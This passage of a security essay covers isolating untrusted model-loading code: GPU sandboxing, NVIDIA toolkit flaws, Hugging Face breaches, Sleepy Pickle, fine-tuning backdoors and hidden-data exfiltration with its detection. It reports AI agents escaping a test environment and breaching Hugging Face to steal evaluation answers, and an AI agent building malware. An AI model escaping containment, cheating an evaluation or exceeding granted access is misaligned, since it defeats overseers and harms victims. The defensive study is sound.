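A GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor, using direct memory access (DMA). This makes copying 14 GB of weights to the card fast, but it bypasses the processor's usual checks that keep programs out of each other's memory. Separate hardware called the IOMMU can limit a device to particular areas of memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes a way to give programs direct access to a device within those limits. In an ordinary container, however, the model's code shares the host's driver with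 everything else and relies on it to keep each program's GPU access separate.

A GPU's memory can leak data between programs even if no code escapes the sandbox. In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read what another had left in a small, fast area of GPU memory. On an AMD card, the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

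A program can also gather information about other programs from how busy a shared GPU is. *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026) proposed that gVisor require users to explicitly enable access to NVIDIA's performance-measuring tools, because a container could use them to spy on another container sharing the GPU. The researcher has no other customers on her workstation, but her browser may use the same GPU.

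### Giving a sandbox access to a GPU

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit puts the device files and driver libraries inside an ordinary container. The class then sends its requests to the host's driver, and only a seccomp filter, if one is set, can block them on the way.

gVisor adds a proxy, which copies each request and forwards it to the host's driver. Its filter permits only the requests that the proxy supports, and by default the proxy leaves out features for graphics and video. This blocks flaws in the unsupported parts of the driver, and gVisor keeps most of its protection for the rest of the kernel. It gives little protection against flaws in the requests it forwards, and it doesn't check the memory areas used for DMA. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) explicitly excluded from the project's goals any isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware provide.

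gVisor's developers therefore tell users to update NVIDIA's drivers promptly. That can be awkward, because the format of the requests changes between driver versions and gVisor supports only selected ones. A user may have to choose between waiting for gVisor to support a fixed driver and running the load without gVisor.

Passthrough assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver then runs inside that machine, according to a Kata Containers guide. If the code exploits a flaw in the driver, it gains control of the guest's kernel but must still escape the guest. With passthrough, the boundary between guest and host also depends on the IOMMU and on the GPU's hardware and firmware. ShadowCurse (2026), proposing to add passthrough to Firecracker, calls the IOMMU mandatory because the device could otherwise reach any of the host's memory.

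Passthrough is inconvenient on a workstation. The host has to give up the card, so the researcher would lose her display unless she had a second GPU or one built into the processor. The IOMMU also groups some devices, and the whole group has to go to the same virtual machine. A graphics card often shares a group with its own audio controller. Before anyone gives the card to another virtual machine, they should reset it and clear its memory.

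NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one card. They can take turns using the whole GPU, or the owner can use a feature called MIG to divide its hardware into separate instances. The Kata Containers guide shows an 80 GB card with instances of two sizes. The smaller has 9.5 GiB of memory, too little for the researcher's 14 GB of weights. The larger has 19.5 GiB, and up to three fit on the card. MIG separates virtual machines more than taking turns does, but NVIDIA's manager software on the host becomes part of the trusted base. gVisor's proxy doesn't support the device files that control MIG.

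Only some microVMs support GPUs. Kata Containers' *Hypervisors* lists five monitors that Kata can use and marks only QEMU as supporting GPUs. The list describes Kata's own support, which can be narrower than the monitor's. Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor* (2026) reports that Cloud Hypervisor, one of the other four, does support GPU passthrough. QEMU's stripped-down `microvm` configuration does not, because it has no PCI devices and a graphics card is a PCI device. Unikraft, another virtual machine platform, added support for NVIDIA GPUs in its *Release 12*. Firecracker's passthrough proposal was still open in June 2026.

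People who want a GPU inside Kata therefore use full QEMU, as in NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers*. QEMU is written in C, is much larger than Firecracker, and supports far more devices. Using it sacrifices some of the benefit of a microVM's small trusted base, but moving NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel is probably worth more. A service could also lose the fast startup that snapshots provide. ShadowCurse's design doesn't allow snapshots of a microVM with a GPU attached, because Firecracker can't save the GPU's internal state.

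### Flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has had several serious flaws. It does part of its work on the host with administrator rights, while reading files and settings from the container. Tymshare's compiler was in a similar situation when it used its own authority on a file name that someone else had supplied.

| Flaw | Cause | Effect on the host | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
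| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked file paths, then used them after they could have changed | Access to all files, leading to full control | 1.17.4, after an incomplete fix |
| CVE-2024-0134 | The toolkit followed misleading links in the image | Creation of unauthorised files | A version after 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged setup program accepted settings from the image | Full control | 1.17.8 |
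| CVE-2026-24260 | The toolkit checked something, then used it after it could have changed | Possible code execution and higher privileges | 1.19.1 |

The security company Wiz found the first of these. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws*, Wiz told NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September. The patch could still be bypassed, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-23359. In a February 2025 alert, the UAE Cyber Security Council told users to install the complete fix, so users had no full protection for roughly five months after Wiz's report.

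Wiz confirmed that the flaw also affected gVisor. gVisor's Sentry can't protect the host from a privileged program that mistakenly puts the host's files inside the sandbox. Kata's guide installs the toolkit inside the virtual machine, where the same mistake should expose only the guest's files.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* says that Wiz reported the 2025 flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May and that NVIDIA published a fix with its security bulletin on 15 July, 59 days later. Amazon issued an advisory for its own version of Linux, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), two days after that. Wiz analysed more than 100,000 cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable, according to SC Media. The estimate counts environments that had the vulnerable software, and many of them may never run an untrusted image.

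The 2026 flaw repeated the general mistake of 2024, a gap between checking something and using it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* records that NVIDIA disclosed the flaw on 1 July and had a patch available the same day. It's unclear how quickly NVIDIA fixed it. The company had reserved the flaw's number on 21 January, but companies can reserve numbers before they have a particular flaw to report. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a fix for Amazon Linux on 20 July, 19 days after the disclosure. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offered no suitable workaround for anyone who couldn't update, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) recorded no exploitation at the time of disclosure.

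To exploit the 2024 and 2025 flaws, an attacker had to control the container image, and a model's repository normally doesn't give them that control. If the researcher builds the image herself and adds the model's files as data, the toolkit finishes its work before the developers' code starts. But if she restarts the same container, the toolkit may process files that the code has changed, which is another reason to discard the container after each load. She should also avoid ready-made images that a model's publisher recommends.

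Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtualisation, especially when customers share machines. Wiz sells cloud security, but repeated flaws in one component, and an incomplete fix for one of them, support its advice.

### Loading and converting without a GPU

The simplest remedy is to leave the GPU out of the load stage. Reading and converting weights is mostly copying numbers, which a CPU does well. Without the GPU's device files, the class can't send requests to NVIDIA's driver, start DMA on the card or read leftover data in its memory. The researcher can also use Firecracker without waiting for it to support GPU passthrough.

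Wiz found that installing NVIDIA's toolkit makes it Docker's default software for starting containers, so even a container that doesn't need a GPU may go through it. To avoid this, the researcher should explicitly choose Docker's ordinary software for starting containers or convert the model on a machine without the toolkit.

The main cost is memory. If P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter in the network, c the bytes per parameter in the file, and f the fraction of the file held in memory at once, then peak memory for the weights is roughly

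P(b + fc).

For the researcher's model, P is 7 billion and c is 2. PyTorch creates four-byte numbers by default, so careless loading can use three times the file's size in memory.

| Method | Network | File data in memory | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-byte network, whole file at once | 28 GB | 14 GB | 42 GB |
| Two-byte network, whole file at once | 14 GB | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| Two-byte network, file in parts of up to 5 GB | 14 GB | 5 GB | 19 GB |
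| No network; tensors passed out one at a time | None | 14 GB | 14 GB |

Python, PyTorch and the operating system might need another 2 or 3 GB. A workstation with 32 GB could run every method except the first, although the second would leave little memory for other programs. The last method suits a pickle that contains only tensors, because the trusted program outside the sandbox needs only the numbers, not a working network. Some pickles contain a whole network object, and the developers' class may have to build it before the numbers are available.

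Checking the converted model against the original requires running it, which is slower without a GPU. To generate each token, the processor has to read all 14 GB of weights from memory. At 50 GB per second, a plausible speed for a desktop computer, that allows at most three or four tokens a second. This is fast enough to compare answers to a few short prompts, but most people would find it tedious for hours of work.

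Some model classes won't load without a GPU. A class may compile GPU code as soon as Python imports it, or use a compressed weight format that only a GPU routine can unpack. The researcher then needs a GPU unless the weights are in safetensors and can be read without the class. A virtual machine with GPU passthrough is the safest way to provide one.

Leaving out the GPU doesn't strengthen the rest of the boundary, so if the sandbox is a container, the class can still attack the host's kernel through ordinary system calls. The server will usually need the GPU later, but by then only reviewed code sends requests to the driver, and the attacker controls little more than the values of the weights.

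If an unreviewed forward method has to stay in the server, the researcher can either give the server a GPU through passthrough or run the model on the CPU at three or four tokens a second.

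## What did sandboxes stop or miss when such code ran in real services?

The developers' class can break out of a carefully configured container only through a flaw in the kernel, a driver or the container software. Four well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026, two from research and two real attacks, involved no such flaw. All four concern Hugging Face, and each shows what hostile code in a repository could reach from inside a service or what it was written to look for there.

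### An uploaded model on hosted inference, 2024

Hugging Face runs models on its own servers so visitors can try them without downloading them. In 2024, researchers at Wiz tested what a hostile model could do there. They copied GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, altered its pickle to give them a remote shell when loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickles and labelled the dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many of its users still relied on the format.

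After the shell worked, the researchers built a more convenient version. Their pickle replaced functions that handled the model's output in the service's own Python code. The model answered ordinary questions as usual, but a message containing a chosen keyword ran a command. The result came back as the model's reply, so blocking outgoing connections would not have stopped the researchers from receiving it.

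The model ran in a container on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that starts containers and distributes them among the machines. Kubernetes calls each machine a node and runs containers in units called pods. From their pod, the researchers could contact the cloud metadata service and obtain the node's identity, which had more permissions in the cluster than the pod did. With that identity, they could list the other pods and read secrets that would have let them move further into the cluster. They concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

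Wiz refers to "container escape techniques", but its account mentions no flaw in the kernel or the container software. In a shorter record of the same work, Wiz attributes the access to common misconfigurations of Amazon's Kubernetes service. The network let the researchers send a request to the metadata service, and once they held a node's identity, the cluster gave them the same access as any node.

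The team had less success with a running application in Spaces, the service where Hugging Face's users host their own programs. They found that container "quite restrictive and isolated", so they moved their code to an earlier step, in which Hugging Face builds the application's container image. The build process sent finished images to an internal store that also held other customers' images. The store did not restrict who could read or replace images, so the researchers could have overwritten any of them. Hugging Face had confined the running application well, but this did not protect the store from code that ran during the build.

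Wiz recommended a setting that stops the metadata service's replies from reaching the node's pods, along with authentication for the image store. Hugging Face worked with the researchers on fixes, adopted Wiz's monitoring and scanning products, and was having a penetration test done to check the results. PyTorch's default loader would now also refuse the pickle. Access to the metadata service was a more lasting problem.

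### The safetensors conversion service, 2024

Hugging Face offered a free conversion service to help users move away from pickle. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository. The service then loaded the repository's pickle, saved the weights as safetensors and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The pull request came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

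The service loaded these pickles without restrictions. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had already reported that the conversion tool allowed arbitrary code execution. In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the machine-learning security vendor HiddenLayer, showed how an attacker could use this flaw to hijack the public service.

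An early test on a local copy of the converter failed because the converter rejected any difference above 1% between the sizes of the old and new files, and the added code exceeded that limit. HiddenLayer then made a pickle that replaced the size check with a harmless function before the check ran. The altered model also passed through the live service.

The converter ran in a container on Spaces, which protected Hugging Face's servers, and HiddenLayer did not claim to have escaped the container. But the same program opened the pull requests, so it needed the bot's access token, and according to its source code, it kept the token in an environment variable. The container could also reach the internet, which HiddenLayer confirmed by submitting a model that made the converter contact a server outside Hugging Face. An attacker could have sent the token out the same way, but the researchers did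 not take it.

An attacker with the token could have proposed altered weights to any repository on the site, under the name of a bot that owners trusted. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Microsoft and Google had each accepted some. An owner can't judge such a proposal by reading it, because the file is an enormous block of numbers. HiddenLayer found no sign of compromise in the popular Google model it used as an example.

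HiddenLayer also tested whether one conversion could affect the next. It built its own Space to resemble the service, changed a function in the running program and reloaded the page, and the change persisted. If the real converter behaved the same way, one malicious pickle could have tampered with other people's models during conversion and collected the tokens that users supplied to convert private repositories. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers tested an imitation.

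HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. PyTorch's current default setting would block the researchers' pickle, but a converter that turned this setting off to accept more models would need the separation that Hugging Face's converter lacked. HiddenLayer recommended against running arbitrary code, even in a sandbox, in the same application as an important public service.

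### The dataset worker, July 2026

The attackers in Hugging Face's July 2026 breach exploited a dataset loader, but the lesson also applies to model loaders, which work in much the same way. Both read a configuration that a stranger wrote and may load other files or code it points to, with all the permissions of their process. The attack used a template that ran as code and a feature of HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. Model loaders also process templates, and Keras's older model format is built on HDF5.

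The attackers were AI agents running OpenAI's models that had left the company's test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. trackr.live's analysis of the breach, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat the evaluation by stealing its solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the initial access to two ways of running code on a worker, a process that handles uploaded datasets. On 27 July the company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary by the security company Elastic, the timeline clarified that one of the two routes ran code and the other only disclosed files.

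The file disclosure didn't require a bug in the HDF5 library. An HDF5 file can refer to data in another file, which the library will read. The agents uploaded datasets that pointed to files on the worker itself, including one that held its environment variables. The library read them with the worker's permissions, and the service returned their contents. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* calls this a confused deputy problem, and it closely resembles the accident with Tymshare's compiler. The HDF Group maintains the library and has an interest in placing the fault elsewhere, but it has also opened a discussion about how the library could help applications restrict such references.

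The worker was confined to a pod in a production cluster, and the loader could contact only the web addresses on an approved list. Elastic reports that the list blocked the agents when they tried to make the loader fetch data from the metadata service. They then turned to local files, which the list did not cover. Once the template let them run their own code, they could bypass the loader and contact the metadata service directly.

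What followed is a practical example of the closure in the containment condition, where each permission makes further ones available. The steps below come from trackr.live's analysis.

| What the agents had | What it gave them |
|---|---|
| Code running in the worker's pod | The node's identity, from the metadata service |
| The node's identity | Access tokens for a storage driver's accounts, which the cluster issued on request |
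| The storage driver's permissions | New pods anywhere in the cluster, administrator control of eleven nodes, and the cluster's stored secrets |
| The stored secrets | Administrator rights on two clusters, a key to the company's private network, and a key for signing identity tokens |

The agents took control of a node from inside a pod by having the cluster create a privileged pod, a container with most of its restrictions switched off and the node's files attached. This worked because the storage driver's account had permission to create pods and no rule prohibited privileged ones. The original pod's sandbox did not prevent this, since the agents did not have to break out of it. Encrypting the stored secrets did not help either, because the cluster decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it.

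The signing key was especially valuable because the agents could use it to issue themselves valid tokens, whereas a stolen access token eventually expires. The system that normally issued tokens would have no record of the ones they made. trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in a service that never releases it, behind a second program that checks each signing request. Otherwise, anyone who took over the token issuer could have the service sign anything.

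Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including about two and a half days inside its systems. The agents reached five datasets containing solutions to security challenges. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, or with its published software. The agents also used a stolen credential to propose a change to internal source code, aimed at the system that builds the company's software. They had permission to propose the change, but a policy on what the build system would execute stopped them from altering its scripts.

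Hugging Face closed both routes into the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and set stricter rules for what its clusters will run. According to trackr.live, its monitoring system had connected the signs of the attack but hadn't rated them serious enough to call anyone. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. One of the stolen keys was for Tailscale's private-network software. Tailscale said that safer defaults and credentials tied to a program's identity could have reduced the risk.

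Calif, a security research company, also describes the agents using the metadata service to read the node's credentials from a worker's pod. Wiz had done the same from the inference service two years earlier and had recommended blocking that access. The dataset workers evidently still had it, and a fix to the inference service alone would not have removed it.

### Models that sent stolen data to Hugging Face, November 2026

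On 24 November 2026, the software security company JFrog reported a set of malicious models that spread through Hugging Face and also used it to collect stolen data. According to ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what appeared to be a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. The uploaded model's configuration used `auto_map` to point the loader to the attacker's Python files.

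The attacker had prepared for users who refused remote code. Two pickle files contained the same payload, and the chat template contained code meant to escape Jinja's sandbox. Current defaults handle all of this fairly well. Transformers asks for consent before running the Python files, PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects the pickles, and Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that blocked the escape attempt. Inference servers that use plain Jinja don't have this template sandbox.

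If the payload ran, it collected environment variables, any token that Kubernetes had given the pod, and details of the machine and its GPU. It then uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using a write token included in the payload. A firewall that allowed connections only to the model hub would have allowed the upload. In April, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had already described a malicious JavaScript package that stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. According to Elastic, the agents in the July breach also used datasets on the site to pass data.

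JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and tested the models. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after uploading the first model, the agent ran the payload on its own machine, which published its API key and database password. Any sandbox the agent used for its tests left these credentials within reach of the payload, which was designed to exploit the same mistake in other systems.

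Five hours later, the same account, now under a different name, published a second model. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. A model without weights can't work, but a user would find that out only after the Python files had run. The code in this version looked for model folders and database settings, apparently those of one model-serving platform.

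Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the models had reached a real victim, so there is no evidence of how any company's sandbox would have performed. JFrog published rules for detecting the files, which will catch copies but probably not a rewritten version. As a more general measure, ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

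### Broken boundaries and excess authority

Code can gain authority that nobody granted through a flaw in the sandbox's boundary, or it can have excess authority because the grant, G, was too large from the start. The last column below lists the limit from the authority table that should have stopped each attack. These entries are inferences, because nobody has rerun the attacks against the tighter settings.

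| Case | Confinement | Within reach | Did the boundary break? | Control that should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference, 2024 | Container in a shared cluster | The node's identity, then the cluster's secrets | No | No network except messages and replies |
| Conversion service, 2024 | Container on Spaces | The bot's token; the internet | No | No credentials and no network while converting |
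| Dataset worker, July 2026 | Pod; list of web addresses in the loader | Secrets in the environment; the node's identity | No; the cluster granted a privileged pod | No network, no credentials, and access only to the dataset's own files |
| Malicious models, November 2026 | Depends on the user | Environment variables; cluster tokens; uploads to the hub | No known victim | No network and no credentials |

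The inference is strongest for the two research cases, because each team described the request its attack depended on. If Wiz's pod had been unable to contact the metadata service, the researchers would still have had a shell, but in a container with little of value, and they would have had to look for another way out of it.

The conversion service would have needed a different design, because some program has to hold the bot's token. A second program outside the sandbox could have held it, checked the converted file, opened the pull request and discarded the sandbox after each conversion. A malicious pickle could then have falsified only its own conversion.

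It is less certain that a sandbox would have stopped the July breach. With an empty environment, the file disclosure would have revealed few secrets, and without a network connection the agents could not have obtained the node's identity or sent requests to the cluster. But they tried thousands of actions over several days and changed methods whenever one failed, so they might have gone on to look for a flaw in the kernel. An earlier trackr.live post, *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, makes the more modest point that the main problem was how much an attacker could reach from the worker, which existed only to handle untrusted input.

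None of this shows that container boundaries are strong. An attacker who can ask for a node's credentials has no reason to use a kernel exploit to get them. Once companies remove the easy routes, more attackers will try to break through the boundary, as some already have. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) presented an escape from a container at the cloud company DigitalOcean through the 2024 flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit. The node's excess permissions made the escape worse, because its credentials led to customers' secrets, source code and models.

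We can also learn little from four cases about how often sandboxes work. A company may never notice that its sandbox stopped an attack, and it has little reason to publish if it does. Companies whose sandboxes fail often publish very little too. *Every credential was a read*, a commentary by Delinea, which sells access controls, observes that almost nobody discloses a breach in as much detail as Hugging Face did in July. Hugging Face probably appears in all four cases partly because it is the largest target and partly because it lets outsiders test its systems and writes about what went wrong.

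Most recorded sandbox successes appear as details in accounts of failures, such as the address list that blocked the agents' first requests and the policy that protected the build system. Wiz mentioned the restrictive container on Spaces while explaining why it moved on to the build process. If the build process had been equally restrictive, Wiz might have had nothing to report about Spaces.

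## What harm can the code do with the authority it must be given?

Even if the researcher applies every control in that table and the sandbox has no flaws, the developers' class can still read 14 GB of weights and write 14 GB of tensors, because loading requires both.

Code that is allowed to build a model can also build a different model from the one expected. Legitimate loading code often changes the model's numbers as it loads them, for example by transposing a matrix, merging two sets of weights or converting four-byte numbers to two-byte ones. A malicious class can use the same operations to change how the model behaves. By the containment condition, a sandbox that permits legitimate loading can't block this.

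### Sleepy Pickle

In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* demonstrated this with a technique called Sleepy Pickle. According to the article, sandboxing, firewalls and limits on outgoing traffic can prevent a malicious pickle from badly damaging the user's system or stealing data from it, so the technique instead targets the people who use the model afterwards.

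The payload ran while the pickle was loading and altered the model in memory. It could change some of the weights or replace the model's methods with versions that handled every input and output.

In the first demonstration, the researchers changed a small part of GPT-2-XL's weights so that the model gave dangerous medical advice but kept its other knowledge. The payload added less than 0.1% to the file size. It also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so an attacker could target one region and leave everyone else with a normal model. In the second, a replacement method recorded what users submitted and returned all of it when an input contained a secret word. In the third, a model that summarised web pages added malicious links to its summaries.

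These attacks used only the model, its inputs and its outputs, all of which a model server already has. They were proofs of concept, and Trail of Bits gave no success rates. GPT-2-XL was also small and about five years old. But the second and third attacks hardly depend on the model, because ordinary Python code carried them out.

PyTorch's default loader and PickleBall would both stop such a pickle, but neither covers a custom class.

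### Stealing secrets during fine-tuning

Later research has moved from pickles to the code shipped with models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that downloads a model with custom code and fine-tunes it on private data. The company trains on a machine with no outside connection, then offers the finished model to the public as an online service. The attacker wrote the model's code but has no access to the company's machines.

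During training, the code looks for text that resembles passwords and access keys. It makes the model memorise each password or key, together with a query that will retrieve it. It also keeps this extra training out of the loss, the error figure the company would be watching. Once the service is online, the attacker sends the queries like any other customer. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up.

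With a common, inexpensive method of fine-tuning, the attack recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly. The team had planted these secrets in the training data, and real ones may be less regular. The training machine's isolation never failed, but the company itself released the secrets when it put the model online.

Li and colleagues also found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required custom code. Siddiq and colleagues put the figure for the whole site at 1.74%, so custom code is much more common among the models people are most likely to want.

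In *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies an add-on for the software that trains and runs models. The add-on can hide the owner's training settings in the weights or teach the model to reveal them in answers to particular questions. It opens no network connections and starts no other programs, to avoid monitoring tools that look for both. The team recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset it tested. Such an add-on would usually arrive as a malicious package and not in a model's repository, but Rahaman and colleagues note that a pickle could also deliver it.

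### Reading what users type

If the class's forward method has to stay in the server, it receives every message as tokens, which it can easily turn back into text. A chat template receives the text itself. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) points out that even on a user's own machine, a prompt may pass through model-loading code, template processing, memory and an interface that several programs share. Running a model locally keeps prompts away from a cloud provider but still exposes them to code that came with the model.

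The researcher has kept her unpublished papers out of the sandbox, but if she pastes a few paragraphs into the chat and asks for comments, the class receives those paragraphs even though it can't open the papers. File permissions can't prevent this, because the model needs the text in order to comment on it.

On a shared server, the code may also pass data between users. Servers usually process several people's messages in one batch to make better use of the GPU. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds a few operations to a model's graph, the description of its calculations. When one user's message contained a trigger, these operations could copy another user's answer to the attacker or replace it with the attacker's own. A less direct version made the model repeat the other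 user's question. The best variants did this in 93% to 100% of trials on three small language models.

The team also wrote a checker that traces which users' inputs can affect each output. Of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, it proved 361 free of leaks between users for the input sizes tested, found leaks in 269, and was inconclusive on the rest. The leaks it found were accidental and probably hard to exploit. They came from a compression step that used the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so each user's input slightly affected the others' results.

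### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a service program written by someone else. Even when the customer has blocked all unauthorised access to files and other programs, the service can still do harm in two ways. It may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's input to the service's owner.

Lampson saw no general technical solution to the first problem other than certifying the program, but thought the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. That evidence is weaker for a language model, because models that haven't been tampered with also give wrong answers. A user who received medical advice from a model altered by Sleepy Pickle might conclude that the model wasn't very good.

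The second problem is the confinement problem. Lampson listed several ways for a service to leak data. If it has memory, it can collect data and return the data when its owner later calls it, which is how Trail of Bits' second demonstration worked. It can write to a file that its owner can read. It can encode data in the bill for its services. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while another program detects the changes in the machine's speed.

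The last of these is a covert channel, a way to send information through something not meant to carry it. Lampson put the bill in a separate group, legitimate channels, because the service's owner is supposed to receive it. A model's reply resembles the bill because the user is supposed to receive it, and the code can hide a second message in the choice between "large" and "big". Many people now call this a covert channel too.

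Lampson proposed that a confined program should keep no information between calls, and that any program it calls should be either trusted or confined as well. For the remaining channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into each one. The researcher's conversion already does some of this, because a trusted program sets each tensor's name, shape and length. But that program can't set the numbers in the tensor unless it already has them. An attacker who hid one bit in each of 7 billion weights would have 875 MB of storage in any converted model the researcher shared.

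Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could accept some leakage, limiting how much a channel could carry was a less demanding alternative. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner agreed that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

### How much can a reply carry?

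Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanStego*, used a scheme that hides one bit in each token. It divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the half each token comes from represents a 0 or a 1. At that rate, a 500-token answer carries 500 bits, or 62.5 bytes. A secret of 4,096 bytes, about the size of a file with a few private keys, would need

4,096 / 62.5 = 65.5,

or 66 answers.

This estimate assumes that the code controls every token and always has a plausible choice in each half of the vocabulary. In real text, it often doesn't have that choice. After "United", for example, the next word may have to be "States". The estimate also assumes that the attacker sees every answer unaltered and needs no extra bits to correct errors.

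Meier and colleagues trained two models to hide secrets in their answers. The better one sent 32-bit secrets without error 87% of the time, and accuracy fell for longer secrets. People who knew that some answers might contain hidden data judged about 80% of individual answers correctly. Ordinary code in the server wouldn't make the encoding errors, but its answers could look just as odd.

An attacker who is also a user of the server doesn't need to disguise the stolen data. The code can wait for a trigger and then fill the whole answer with it. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each token can carry 15 bits, and the same secret fits in five answers.

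A defender can slow the theft of weights through a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording each answer and the random seed used to produce it, then replaying a sample on a trusted server. If the original server was honest, the replay should produce nearly the same tokens. Small rounding differences cause some harmless mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among them. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed the theft more than 200-fold, assuming the attacker couldn't use other channels, such as timing.

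*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) added a test that combines weak evidence from many answers. The attacks tested in the paper sent between 0.0068 and 0.1831 bits per token. The table shows how many 500-token answers an attacker would need at these and higher rates.

| Hidden bits per token | 40-byte access key | 4,096-byte secret | 14 GB of weights |
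|---|---|---|---|
| 15, with no disguise | 1 | 5 | 15 million |
| 1 | 1 | 66 | 224 million |
| 0.1831, fastest tested | 4 | 358 | 1.2 billion |
| 0.0068, slowest tested | 95 | 9,638 | 33 billion |

The test caught the fastest attack after about nine answers but did not catch the slowest within 250. The answers averaged roughly 280 tokens, so 250 of them could have carried about 59 bytes, more than enough for the access key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates hinder the theft of a whole model but not of a small secret.

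Replaying answers wouldn't help the researcher much, because it requires a trusted program that can run the same model. If she had one, she could use it as her server and discard the developers' class. A second, trusted model could paraphrase each reply to scramble data hidden in word choice, but this might also change the meaning, and it wouldn't remove a message hidden in how long the server takes to respond.

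Keeping a secret out of the sandbox works better than trying to close every channel. If the access key isn't there, the code can't leak it, even through a channel nobody has thought of, whereas closing a channel stops leaks only through that channel. The researcher can keep credentials and files out of the sandbox, but her prompts have to go in. To protect those, she can only choose what to type and who else can use the server or read its replies.

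### Ending the loading process

The simplest response to malicious load-time code is to end the process once the model is ready. If the researcher destroys the whole sandbox, she also removes any helper programs, any functions the code replaced in memory, and any captured data it hadn't yet written out.

Ending the process and discarding the code does not undo what the code wrote to the output. If the code changed a weight from 0.125 to 0.25 before saving, the file still contains 0.25, and the server will later load that value just as it would have loaded the original.

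The code can also survive if the user saves the loaded model as a new pickle. The second part of Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes Sticky Pickle, a payload that, when it runs, changes Python's saving function so that the function adds the payload to the new file. Loading a suspicious pickle and saving it again as a pickle in the same process may therefore only produce another infected copy.

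### Keeping only tensors

Saving only the tensors and running them with reviewed code removes Sticky Pickle, because the new file cannot contain a program for a loader to run. It also removes replaced methods, which would stop Sleepy Pickle's data theft and malicious links. The batch attack would stop too, because the reviewed code would supply its own graph.

The medical advice would survive conversion to safetensors because it was in the weights. So would the secrets that Li and colleagues' model memorised, any data hidden in the weight values, and backdoors trained into the weights before upload. As *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out, safetensors was only meant to prevent code from running at load time.

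In Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*, David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group recommended this kind of conversion to organisations determined to use pickled models. But he called it "more of a Band-Aid", since the user still has to trust whoever produced the weights. The conversion is well worth doing even so, because it limits the attacker to choosing numbers.

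### Comparing the tensors with a signed reference

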